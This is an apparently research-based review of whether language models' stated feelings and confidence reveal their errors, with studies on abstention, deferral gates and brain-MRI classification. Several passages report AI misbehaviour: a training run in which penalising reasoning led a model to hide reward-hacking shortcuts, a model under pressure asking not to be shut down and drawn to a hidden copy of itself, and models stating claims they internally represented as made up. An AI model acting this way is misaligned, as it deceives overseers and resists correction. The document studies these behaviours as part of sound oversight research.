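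A numerical distress rating can still be useful after some suppression. If training lowers every rating by one point, the order of the answers stays the same, and the operator only has to lower the threshold. But if lowering the ratings pushes several of them to the bottom of the scale, answers that used to differ become tied. On a scale from 1 to 7, lowering ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 by three points gives 1, 1, 1 and 2, because the model can't go below 1. A model that averages 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 has very little room left to report that one task went worse than another.

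The warm self-description causes the opposite problem. If a model reports enjoying nearly everything, its reporting that it enjoyed a particular task is no reason to trust the answer.

An operator might try to get around the suppression by asking how a typical person would have felt doing the same work. The low-scoring models seem to answer such questions. However, when the 41 assistants simulated a person, the spread of their distress scores shrank to 40% of its usual size, which suggests that they were drawing on a shared idea of what people are like. The answer might therefore reflect how hard the task looks to anyone and contain little information about how this model handled it.

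### Stable for eight months

Plisiecki and colleagues also found that the scores are very stable. Eight months after the original study, they gave the same statements to the 41 assistants still available. The old and new scores correlated at 0.93 on both scales. The models ranked in nearly the same order, even though their providers may have changed them in the meantime.

Psychologists call this reliability, meaning that a measurement gives much the same result when repeated. (Elsewhere in this subject, a model's reliability means how often it is right.) Validity means that the measurement captures what its user wants to know. Classical test theory connects the two through an upper limit:

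|r(report, errors)| ≤ √(reliability of the report × reliability of the error measure)

If we could identify errors perfectly, a report with a reliability of 0.93 could correlate with them at up to 0.96. But the correlation could also be zero, because reliability limits only its maximum.

Stated confidence can be steady but nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. The small post-trained models that Cacioli describes state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

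A model's score can also be stable because the model habitually agrees with whatever it reads. To detect this habit, the new questionnaire includes pairs of contradictory statements, such as one about being nervous and one about being calm. The tendency to agree correlated with the distress score at 0.44 to 0.64, so some of the apparent distress may just reflect that tendency. Plisiecki and colleagues also cite a study by Contreras, who developed a separate questionnaire for language models and tested it on 25 of them. It was highly reliable, but its scores largely failed to predict how the models behaved in open-ended replies.

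The 0.93 is also based on comparisons between models, but a user wants to compare answers from a single model. A model could keep the same rank among the 41 for eight months and still give the same rating after every task.

The figure also describes an average of 24 statements. Scores on a single statement correlated, on average, at only 0.56 with scores on the same statement eight months earlier. Questions that the original study happened to ask twice had a similar correlation (0.53), so the instability seems to come from randomness in each reply, with little added by the passage of time. A warning label usually consists of one question, so 0.56 is the more relevant figure. At that reliability, the upper limit on the label's correlation with errors falls to 0.75.

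### Rewording the question

Plisiecki and colleagues wrote three versions of every statement to test whether the scores depend on particular sentences. For example, they paraphrased "Unable to relax" as "I find it hard to relax", and the third version described a different sign of tension, a body that stays wound up when nothing is wrong. Scores from the different versions had an average correlation of 0.84, so rephrasing hardly mattered at this level.

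Wording mattered much more for single statements. For each one, the researchers calculated how much models differed when answering as themselves, relative to how much they differed when simulating a person. The statements with the highest values should best reveal gating. But these values correlated with the original study's at only 0.54 when the text was identical, 0.39 after paraphrasing and 0.11 in the third version. If an operator picked the most revealing statement from one test, a slight rewording might make it no more revealing than most.

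Changing what the question asks about has a larger effect than changing its style. Some of the warm statements stopped measuring warmth when the researchers replaced the language of experience with the language of function, as in "I process…". When they asked models to report their own functional analog of each state instead of the state itself, the models' ranking changed, and the new scores correlated with the usual ones at 0.60 for distress and 0.43 for warmth. Researchers may prefer the functional question to avoid making claims about feelings, but a threshold set with one question will not apply to the other.

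### The numbers on the scale

The range of numbers a model can choose from affects the confidence it reports, even when the wording stays the same. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

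The models used only a few numbers, but those numbers were still informative. Their AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, which is better than many results for stated confidence.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They measured how much of the information implied by a model's performance on the questions also appears in its confidence, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none:

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
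|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The scale from 0 to 20 worked best for every model. The scale from 60 to 100 worked worst because the models barely adapted to it, keeping their confidence ratings close to the top instead of spreading them over the whole range. Unfamiliar ranges also caused outright mistakes. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies fell clearly outside it.

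Part of the difference between scales may come from how Dai and Wang define a confident answer, which is one rated more than 90% of the way up the scale, or 95% in a second version. A rating of 95 passes the 90% cut-off on the 0–100 scale but fails on the 60–100 scale, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. Only a 10 passes on the 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 pass on the 0–20 scale. AUROC would be a fairer way to compare scales because it takes every possible cut-off into account.

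Researchers who ask models about feelings use different scales, such as 0 to 9, 1 to 7 and 1 to 10. If calm ratings bunch together the way confidence ratings do, results from one scale may not apply to another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that changing from numbers to phrases can disturb affective ratings more than competence ratings.

### Playing a role

The role-play account predicts that a model's reports will follow the character it plays. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues told three models from 2024 to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as experts than as laymen, although their accuracy was about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 were also less confident when playing women, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o hardly varied.

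Many companies give their assistant a role before the user types anything. Suppose a company sets a threshold using an assistant with no role, then tells it to act as a senior tax adviser. If every rating rises by ten points, more wrong answers will pass the threshold.

Playing an emotional role can also change how confident a model says it is. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models judged the relevance of texts while simulating personality traits. Simulating high neuroticism, which in people is a tendency towards anxiety and worry, reduced their overconfidence, as did simulating low conscientiousness. Reducing overconfidence may improve calibration without improving discrimination.

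Other studies found almost no effect of this kind. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues told a GPT model that it was "confident" or "cautious" and saw minimal differences in its stated confidence, calibration and AUROC. Dai and Wang found that telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster barely changed how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Swapping the labels at the two ends of the confidence scale reduced this separation only slightly.

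The timing of the question may explain some of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues had the model reason in writing first, and Dai and Wang asked for an answer along with the rating, so in both studies the model could base its rating on its own work. Xu and colleagues asked models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer, without answering any of them. A model that hasn't attempted the questions might rely more on what people expect of an expert or a layman. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and roles.

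Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking models for one estimate per ten questions, separately from the answers. On 100 obscure factual questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 87% when it gave estimates and answers together, and it got 31% right. When it gave them separately, its confidence averaged 25%, and it got 36% right. Across nine sets of multiple-choice science questions, its average calibration error fell from 23 to 13 percentage points, or about 43%. (The paper reports 58%, but it appears to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude.) However, one estimate for ten questions can't show which answers are wrong.

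### Who seems to be asking

A model's response can also depend on who appears to be asking. Anthropic takes readings from emotion probes while it interviews its models about their welfare. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Fable and Mythos* that when Anthropic opened its questions to Claude Mythos 5 with a greeting from its model welfare team, the readings for joy and tranquillity rose and those for sadness and fear fell.

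The change appeared in the model's internal readings and possibly in its words. Comparing the self-report with a probe might therefore not reveal the problem, because the greeting could make both look calm. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model about its feelings can displace the state in question, and here a single introductory sentence seems to have had a similar effect.

Mowshowitz considers two explanations for the effect. Anthropic's training may have taught the model to show positive emotions when it recognises a welfare test, thoroughly enough to change the probe readings. Or the model may ordinarily treat such questions as coming from a distressed user, and a greeting from the welfare team removes that assumption. He suggests repeating the test with a joyful user to see whether the effect reverses. A simpler possibility is that the probes are picking up the composed tone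 that an official interview calls for. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues studied in an earlier Claude model mostly follow the tone of the reply that the model is about to write. Greetings from another Anthropic team would be a useful control.

Small changes of framing within the interviews mattered less. Mowshowitz describes the model's answers as reasonably robust, though less so than those of Claude Opus 4.8. Changing the setting had a dramatic effect. In ordinary interviews the model showed little concern about its own continuation, but under sustained pressure in a supposed therapy session, it asked Anthropic to thank it by name, said it was drawn to the idea of a hidden copy of itself, and asked not to be shut down. Neither set of answers is obviously the true one. Testing different wordings within a single setting can make a report look far more robust than it is.

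Self-reports meant to catch errors have to be tested in a setting that matches the one where they will be used. If an operator sets a threshold from ratings collected in an obvious evaluation, the threshold may not work in deployment, because the model may give calmer or gloomier ratings when it is helping a customer.

### Penalising what a model admits

In all of these cases, the change in the report is a side effect. An experiment at Google on models' written reasoning shows what may happen when training acts on the report directly. Models sometimes mention in this reasoning that they are taking a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test. This self-report about behaviour is useful because it gives readers a reason not to trust the result.

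Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

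Suppose the number of shortcuts rises in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, and that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 and leaving 11 unmentioned. By the end it would take 126, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. Counting only the admissions would suggest a modest improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

Suppose, for example, that passing the test earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and visible cheating loses half a point. A model that can't solve the problem honestly gets 0 for admitting defeat, 0.5 for cheating openly and 1 for cheating silently. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it favours silent cheating even if the model has no intention to deceive.

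*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, warns that it can be hard to tell when a model's reasoning has stopped revealing what the model is doing. It recommends that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if doing so has drawbacks. The same concern came up when Anthropic consulted snapshots of Mythos about its training. According to Mowshowitz, the snapshots' strongest request was that Anthropic not interfere with honest self-reports.

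A penalty for sounding frustrated could work in the same way, since a model can avoid it by becoming less frustrated or by no longer mentioning its frustration. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm replies, its internal signs of negative emotion fell along with the frustrated language, so the second outcome isn't inevitable. The replies alone couldn't have shown this, because they would have looked just as calm if only the language had changed.

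Google could tell the difference because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. An operator who relies on a model's reported feelings could similarly keep a set of questions with known answers and, after each update, measure what share of the model's wrong answers come with a warning. If that share falls but the model makes as many mistakes as before, the update has reduced the warnings without making the model more accurate.

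## Whether models hold back answers when they report doubt

A model that can tell, even roughly, when it is likely to be wrong could decline to answer. If it states 40% confidence and answers anyway, the user has to check the answer. Several experiments have tested whether models abstain when their doubt is high, and whether they abstain more when the prompt attaches serious consequences to mistakes.

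### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

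A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 80% likely to be right should abstain, because answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. At 95% it should answer, because the average score is half a point. At 90% the average score for answering is zero.

A model can break this rule because its signal is poor or because it ignores a good one. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of 60 questions right and a 30% chance on each of another 40, answering only the 60 earns 30 points on average at t = 0.9. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it should treat every question as having a 69% chance, abstain throughout and score 0. If it can but answers everything anyway, it gets about 69 right and 31 wrong, and scores −210.

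Overconfidence also makes stated confidence a poor signal of when to hold back an answer. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Even if it followed the rule perfectly, it would answer nearly every question at t = 0.9 and lose an average of 0.8 points per question.

### Stated confidence and the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and larger DeepSeek and Qwen models, none of which is among the current leading models. Each model first had to choose an option. In a separate prompt, it saw its answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". Later it got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

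In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits Kumaran's other finding that "90% sure" partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The model gave its rating and made its decision in separate prompts, so the written rating can't have caused the abstention. Both presumably draw on the same internal assessment.

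GPT-4o's token probabilities were a good signal, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of similar questions. The model tended to abstain when they were low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The transition was gradual, with a 10-point increase in confidence making abstention only about 12 percentage points less likely.

The result was a poor selection of answers:

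| GPT-4o on 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 | 274 | −2,630 |
| Could abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 | 166 | −906 |

Abstaining removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones. This lowers the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point and raises it if the penalty is 9, although with the 9-point penalty, never answering would have scored higher still. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions, and the confidence scores were roughly bell-shaped, about 94% of answers would have been right had an outside rule selected the same number by token probability.

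The prompt may explain part of this gap. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and an instruction to abstain if none seemed clearly correct. GPT-4o may have declined some questions because of that warning.

Gemma, by contrast, had only a weak signal of whether its answers were correct. Its token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe on its activations just before the answer did no better, at 0.59. Even a model that followed the rule exactly could not have used that signal to choose well which questions to answer.

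### Steering a model towards answering

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes Gemma's decision to answer or abstain by steering its activations. For questions Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of its best answer. They then subtracted the average activations for 25 small-margin questions from the average for 25 large-margin questions, and added the resulting direction, or its reverse, to Gemma's activations while it worked on 500 new questions.

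Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to confidence shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The direction clearly influences the decision, but it may not represent confidence in the answer. The researchers built it from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it could reflect an inclination to pick one of the first four options. The 67% figure has a similar weakness. Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so a shift in probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same as a decision to answer. A better test would use a direction taken from the first round, when there was no fifth option.

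The steering also affected how many questions Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which ones to answer. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

### Stating the threshold or the stakes

In the last round, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, but it was far too cautious. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a required level of about 46%. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the required level was 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following that instruction would never abstain.

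Gemma rarely abstained under the same prompt until the required level reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question when the required level was 100%. With that paraphrase, its confidence predicted its decisions, but a user who wrote the first prompt would have seen it abstain very little.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tells the model how answers are scored instead of giving it a confidence threshold. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence rating, and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also includes the scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

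On questions about obscure facts, 53.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with a plain prompt. With the full I-CALM prompt, the model answered 56.4% of the questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. The researchers then made it guess on the questions it had declined, and found that it had held back 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. It chose which answers to withhold much better than GPT-4o did.

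But GPT-5 mini still answered too often for the stated payoffs. Its answers earned an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. It averaged about 0.34 points per question overall, up from −0.05 with the plain prompt, but it would have averaged 0.40 by replying "I don't know" every time.

An outside rule that accepted the same number of answers, starting with those stated most confidently, did slightly better, with 32.3% wrong. So GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was at least as informative as its own decision to answer. For the Gemini and Llama models in the study, the full prompt did better than the outside rule.

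Simply permitting "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, with GPT-5 mini answering 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answering 0.2%. Across the prompts Zong and colleagues tried, the reward for abstaining had the largest effect on which answers the models gave. Asking for confidence kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles shifted more of their abstentions to questions they were likely to get wrong.

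### More abstention without a moving threshold

When a prompt states the stakes and mentions abstaining, a model that abstains more may be responding to the stakes or only to the mention of abstaining. Moon separated these two explanations by varying the stated threshold and the wording independently. The tests covered three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Under this rule, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *t*.

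At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model can abstain at a constant rate and still follow the rule. If it gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should decline them at every threshold above 50%. With the extra line, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, so the rate had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and their rates still rose by at most 3.4 points as the threshold increased.

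Without the extra line, some decisions contradicted each other. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a stricter one, unless the threshold has changed its estimate. The models violated this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%.

To test whether the models understood the rule but couldn't estimate their chances of being correct, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. For probabilities between the two thresholds, such as 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. Some of them may have trusted their own judgement over the stated probability. But two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored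 0.46 and 0.31 and still barely changed how often they abstained on their own questions. They could partly apply a threshold to a probability stated in the prompt without applying it to their own doubt.

The models did have a usable signal. In a fresh chat, Moon asked each one whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and adjusted this figure using questions with known answers. An outside program then applied the threshold:

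| Threshold | Answered by models with the "I abstain" line | Right among those | Accepted by the outside program | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The program accepted fewer answers as the threshold rose, while the models answered roughly the same share each time. The program's score was clearly higher at 0.5 but only slightly higher at 0.75 and 0.9. When Moon made the adjustment using ordinary trivia and applied it to more obscure facts, the program scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by never answering.

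Training a model to follow the threshold produced fragile results. Moon trained one of the 7-billion-parameter models on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to that prompt raised this to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but adding the same instruction undid its abstention too.

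These are small models. Moon reports that in tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models did abstain more as *t* rose. At *t* = 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering.

### A game that needs no self-report

In Ackerman's delegation game, described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model can either answer each question or hand it to a teammate. The game uses no confidence ratings or stated penalties. The model first sees how often the teammate was right on similar questions. If the teammate gets 70% right, the model should hand over every question that it has less than a 70% chance of answering correctly. The researchers had already tested the model on all the questions, so they knew which ones it could answer.

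Eight of eleven models raised their accuracy this way on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on factual questions with short written answers. Rewriting the factual questions as multiple choice helped several models, while removing the options from the science questions made results worse.

A model can have a useful sense of what it knows but gain nothing from it because its threshold for answering is in the wrong place. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in the earlier test. The highest correlation was 0.32. For a model that knows half the answers and passes on half the questions, this means making the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the correlation may come from visible features of the question, such as its length.

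By this measure, most models had some ability on every set of questions, including the factual ones where their accuracy hadn't improved. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't improve on those because it answered too often, and Grok 3's didn't partly because it passed on too many. Grok 3 was similarly cautious in a version of the game with no teammate, so its caution doesn't seem to come from misjudging the teammate. GPT-4o answered too often in this game but too rarely in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, which suggests that its threshold for answering depends heavily on the setting.

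### Leading models on factual questions

The models in these experiments are mostly old or small. For current models, the best evidence is *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions that models answer without looking anything up. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the rule with t = 0.5. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero, so most would have scored higher by never answering.

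Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was right on 46.9% of questions, wrong on 26.5% and abstained on 26.6%. Anthropic notes that a problem in the model's training run may have affected these results. The larger Claude Mythos 5 was wrong on 20.9% and abstained on only 5.7%.

Mythos 5 made fewer mistakes because it knew more, not because it abstained more often. Sonnet 5 abstained on half of the questions it did not answer correctly, while Mythos 5 abstained on about a fifth. *Behold Mythos!* describes the same pattern in Claude Fable 5, which ranked first among the models tested for factual accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers.

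Google's latest models behave differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version released in October 2026, has Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. But of the questions that Carbon did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to only 11%. These figures are enough to work out roughly how often each model was wrong, and what it would score if a mistake cost 9 points:

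| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Right among answers given | Score per 100 questions at t = 0.5 | Score per 100 questions at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, original | 47% | 27% | 64% | 20 | −192 |
| Claude Mythos 5, original | 73% | 21% | 78% | 53 | −115 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% | 46 | about −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 93% | 54 | about 17 |

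The two versions use different questions, so models can be compared only within a version. The v1.1 calculation also treats partly correct answers as abstentions. At t = 0.5, Carbon and Fable 5.1 have fairly similar scores. At t = 0.9, Carbon would still score higher than a model that never answered, while Fable 5.1 would score far lower. A leading model can therefore hold back most of its wrong answers to factual questions, and whether it does seems to depend on its developer's choices as well as the model's knowledge.

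Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, the lowest rate in the test. A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model holds back answers when it reports doubt, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. These results also don't show how Carbon would respond to a different stated penalty.

Some wrong answers come from models that have the relevant information. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to examine Mythos 5.1 transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most came from an early version of the model. In some, the model made up a claim while its activations represented the claim as made up. In others, it left out a caveat that it apparently considered important. Better self-knowledge would not have prevented these errors. The transcripts were not a random sample, so they can't be used to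 estimate how common such errors are.

### What a feeling could add

An affective label could improve a poor signal only if it contained information about errors that stated confidence lacks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added almost no such information beyond stated confidence. For Gemma, even a probe on the activations did not outperform token probabilities, so there is little reason to expect the model's report that it is "uneasy" to do better.

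If the signal is good but the model doesn't use it, a feeling might still change whether the model answers. Steering along the maze study's Mold direction made models refuse more requests, and an uneasy model might also decline more questions. But if unease works like the steering in Gemma, it will mostly change how many questions the model declines and do little to improve which ones it declines.

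Declining at random can still raise a model's score when mistakes carry a large penalty. At t = 0.9, a model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 2 points per answer, so even random abstentions raise its expected score. At t = 0.5, the same model gains an average of 0.4 points per answer, so unease that made it decline at random would lower its expected score.

Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 expresses negative feelings in ordinary use, the cause is almost always a failed task. If so, distress is a fairly reliable sign that a task has failed. But it may accompany only a small share of failures, and a model that expresses distress about a failed task has presumably noticed the failure and could report it directly.

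Researchers could test whether reporting a feeling helps a model choose which questions to answer by asking for the report just before the model decides, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did with effort. A useful control would ask an irrelevant question, such as how long the prompt is, because Moon's results suggest that almost any added line can change how often a model abstains. The comparison should also hold the number of answered questions fixed, so that a model can't appear to choose better by answering fewer.

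## Whether a stated label can safely decide which answers to act on

Many models answer questions they should have declined, so an operator may prefer to make that decision with a deferral gate, which accepts answers whose score reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The operator sets an error budget, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers, and chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers within it. Because the budget limits the average error rate, a gate with a 5% budget can accept some doubtful answers if the others are safe enough, unlike the answer-or-abstain rule, which depends on each answer's own chance of being right.

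If a model is wrong more often than the budget allows, even a perfect score has to defer some answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

minimum share deferred = (error rate − budget) / (1 − budget)

A model that gets 30% of its answers wrong must defer at least 26% of all its answers to keep the error rate among the rest at or below 5%. With real scores, it must defer more, because they rank some wrong answers above right ones.

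Deferring an answer to a reviewer doesn't make it safe either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that operators also count reviewers' mistakes and refer only as many cases as reviewers have time for. Under this proposal, if no threshold meets all the limits, the system shouldn't process anything on its own, and the operator shouldn't loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

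### Eight models and 3,888 brain MRI slices

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence can be used to decide which of its answers to act on. The study used eight open vision-language models (language models that also accept images) with 3 to 27 billion parameters, two of which reason in writing before they answer. Each model received a single slice of a brain scan, answered whether it showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

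Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. The researchers counted a patient's slice as positive if existing annotations marked at least 25 square millimetres of tumour or treatment-related change, which made 840 of the patients' slices positive. They counted all the volunteers' slices as negative.

No model was good at the task, and their stated confidence didn't reveal this. MedGemma-4B, a model trained on medical data, stated about 95% confidence on average but missed more than half of the lesions. The researchers then tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices. The table gives the largest share of slices that each of four models could keep, along with the share it could keep under a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or everything:

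| Model | Lesions found | Kept at 5% budget | Kept at 10% | Kept at 20% | Kept at 20%, ignoring confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 0 | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 0 | 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |

None of the eight models could keep any slices at the 5% budget. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept about a quarter, and every other model kept at most 2.5%. Qwen3.6-27B was the most accurate on these slices, with 66% of its answers right. If a score had ranked all of its right answers above its wrong ones, about 70% of its answers could have been kept at the 5% budget.

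The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing which answers were right. This favours the gate, so the zeros are strong evidence against it, while the 24.4% could shrink on new patients. The 5% result is also the most sensitive to annotation mistakes. The annotations were based on several types of scan, whereas each model saw only one. As a partial check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only slices with large lesions and negative slices far from any annotated tissue. At 5%, the gate still kept no answers from the four models they tested.

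Confidence was also a poor guide to which cases were hardest. The models found between 3% and 46% of the smallest lesions. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice as many of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% on the largest and 95% on the smallest.

### Which answer, or whether the answer is right

Stated confidence can go with correctness in two ways. A model may be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones of the same kind, such as when it says "yes" to a real tumour and "yes" to a harmless shadow. Or it may state "yes" more confidently than "no" whatever the image, and "yes" may happen to be right more often. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate these using covariance, which is positive when confidence tends to be higher on right answers:

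cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ_yes − μ_no)(PPV − NPV) + q × cov(c, z | yes) + (1 − q) × cov(c, z | no)

Here *c* is the stated confidence, *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the share of "yes" answers, and μ is the mean confidence for "yes" or "no" answers. PPV is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the same for "no". The product before the first plus sign is the answer part, because it depends only on which answer the model gave. The rest is the within-answer part, which is positive if right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones when "yes" and "no" answers are compared separately.

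For Gemma-4-12B, mean confidence was 0.969 on correct "yes" answers and 0.970 on incorrect ones. It was 0.905 on both correct and incorrect "no" answers. Putting these averages into the formula with the model's accuracy gives approximate results, because the averages combine patients and volunteers:

| Gemma-4-12B | Glioma patients | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are "yes" | 52% | 48% |
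| "Yes" answers that are right | 83% | 0% |
| "No" answers that are right | 44% | 100% |
| Answer part | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| Within-answer part | about 0 | 0 |

In both groups, the model is more confident when it says "yes". Among patients, "yes" is usually right, so confidence goes with correctness, but among healthy volunteers every "yes" is wrong, so the model is more confident when it is wrong. The link between confidence and correctness reversed between the two groups for all eight models, although for two of them it was close to zero in both.

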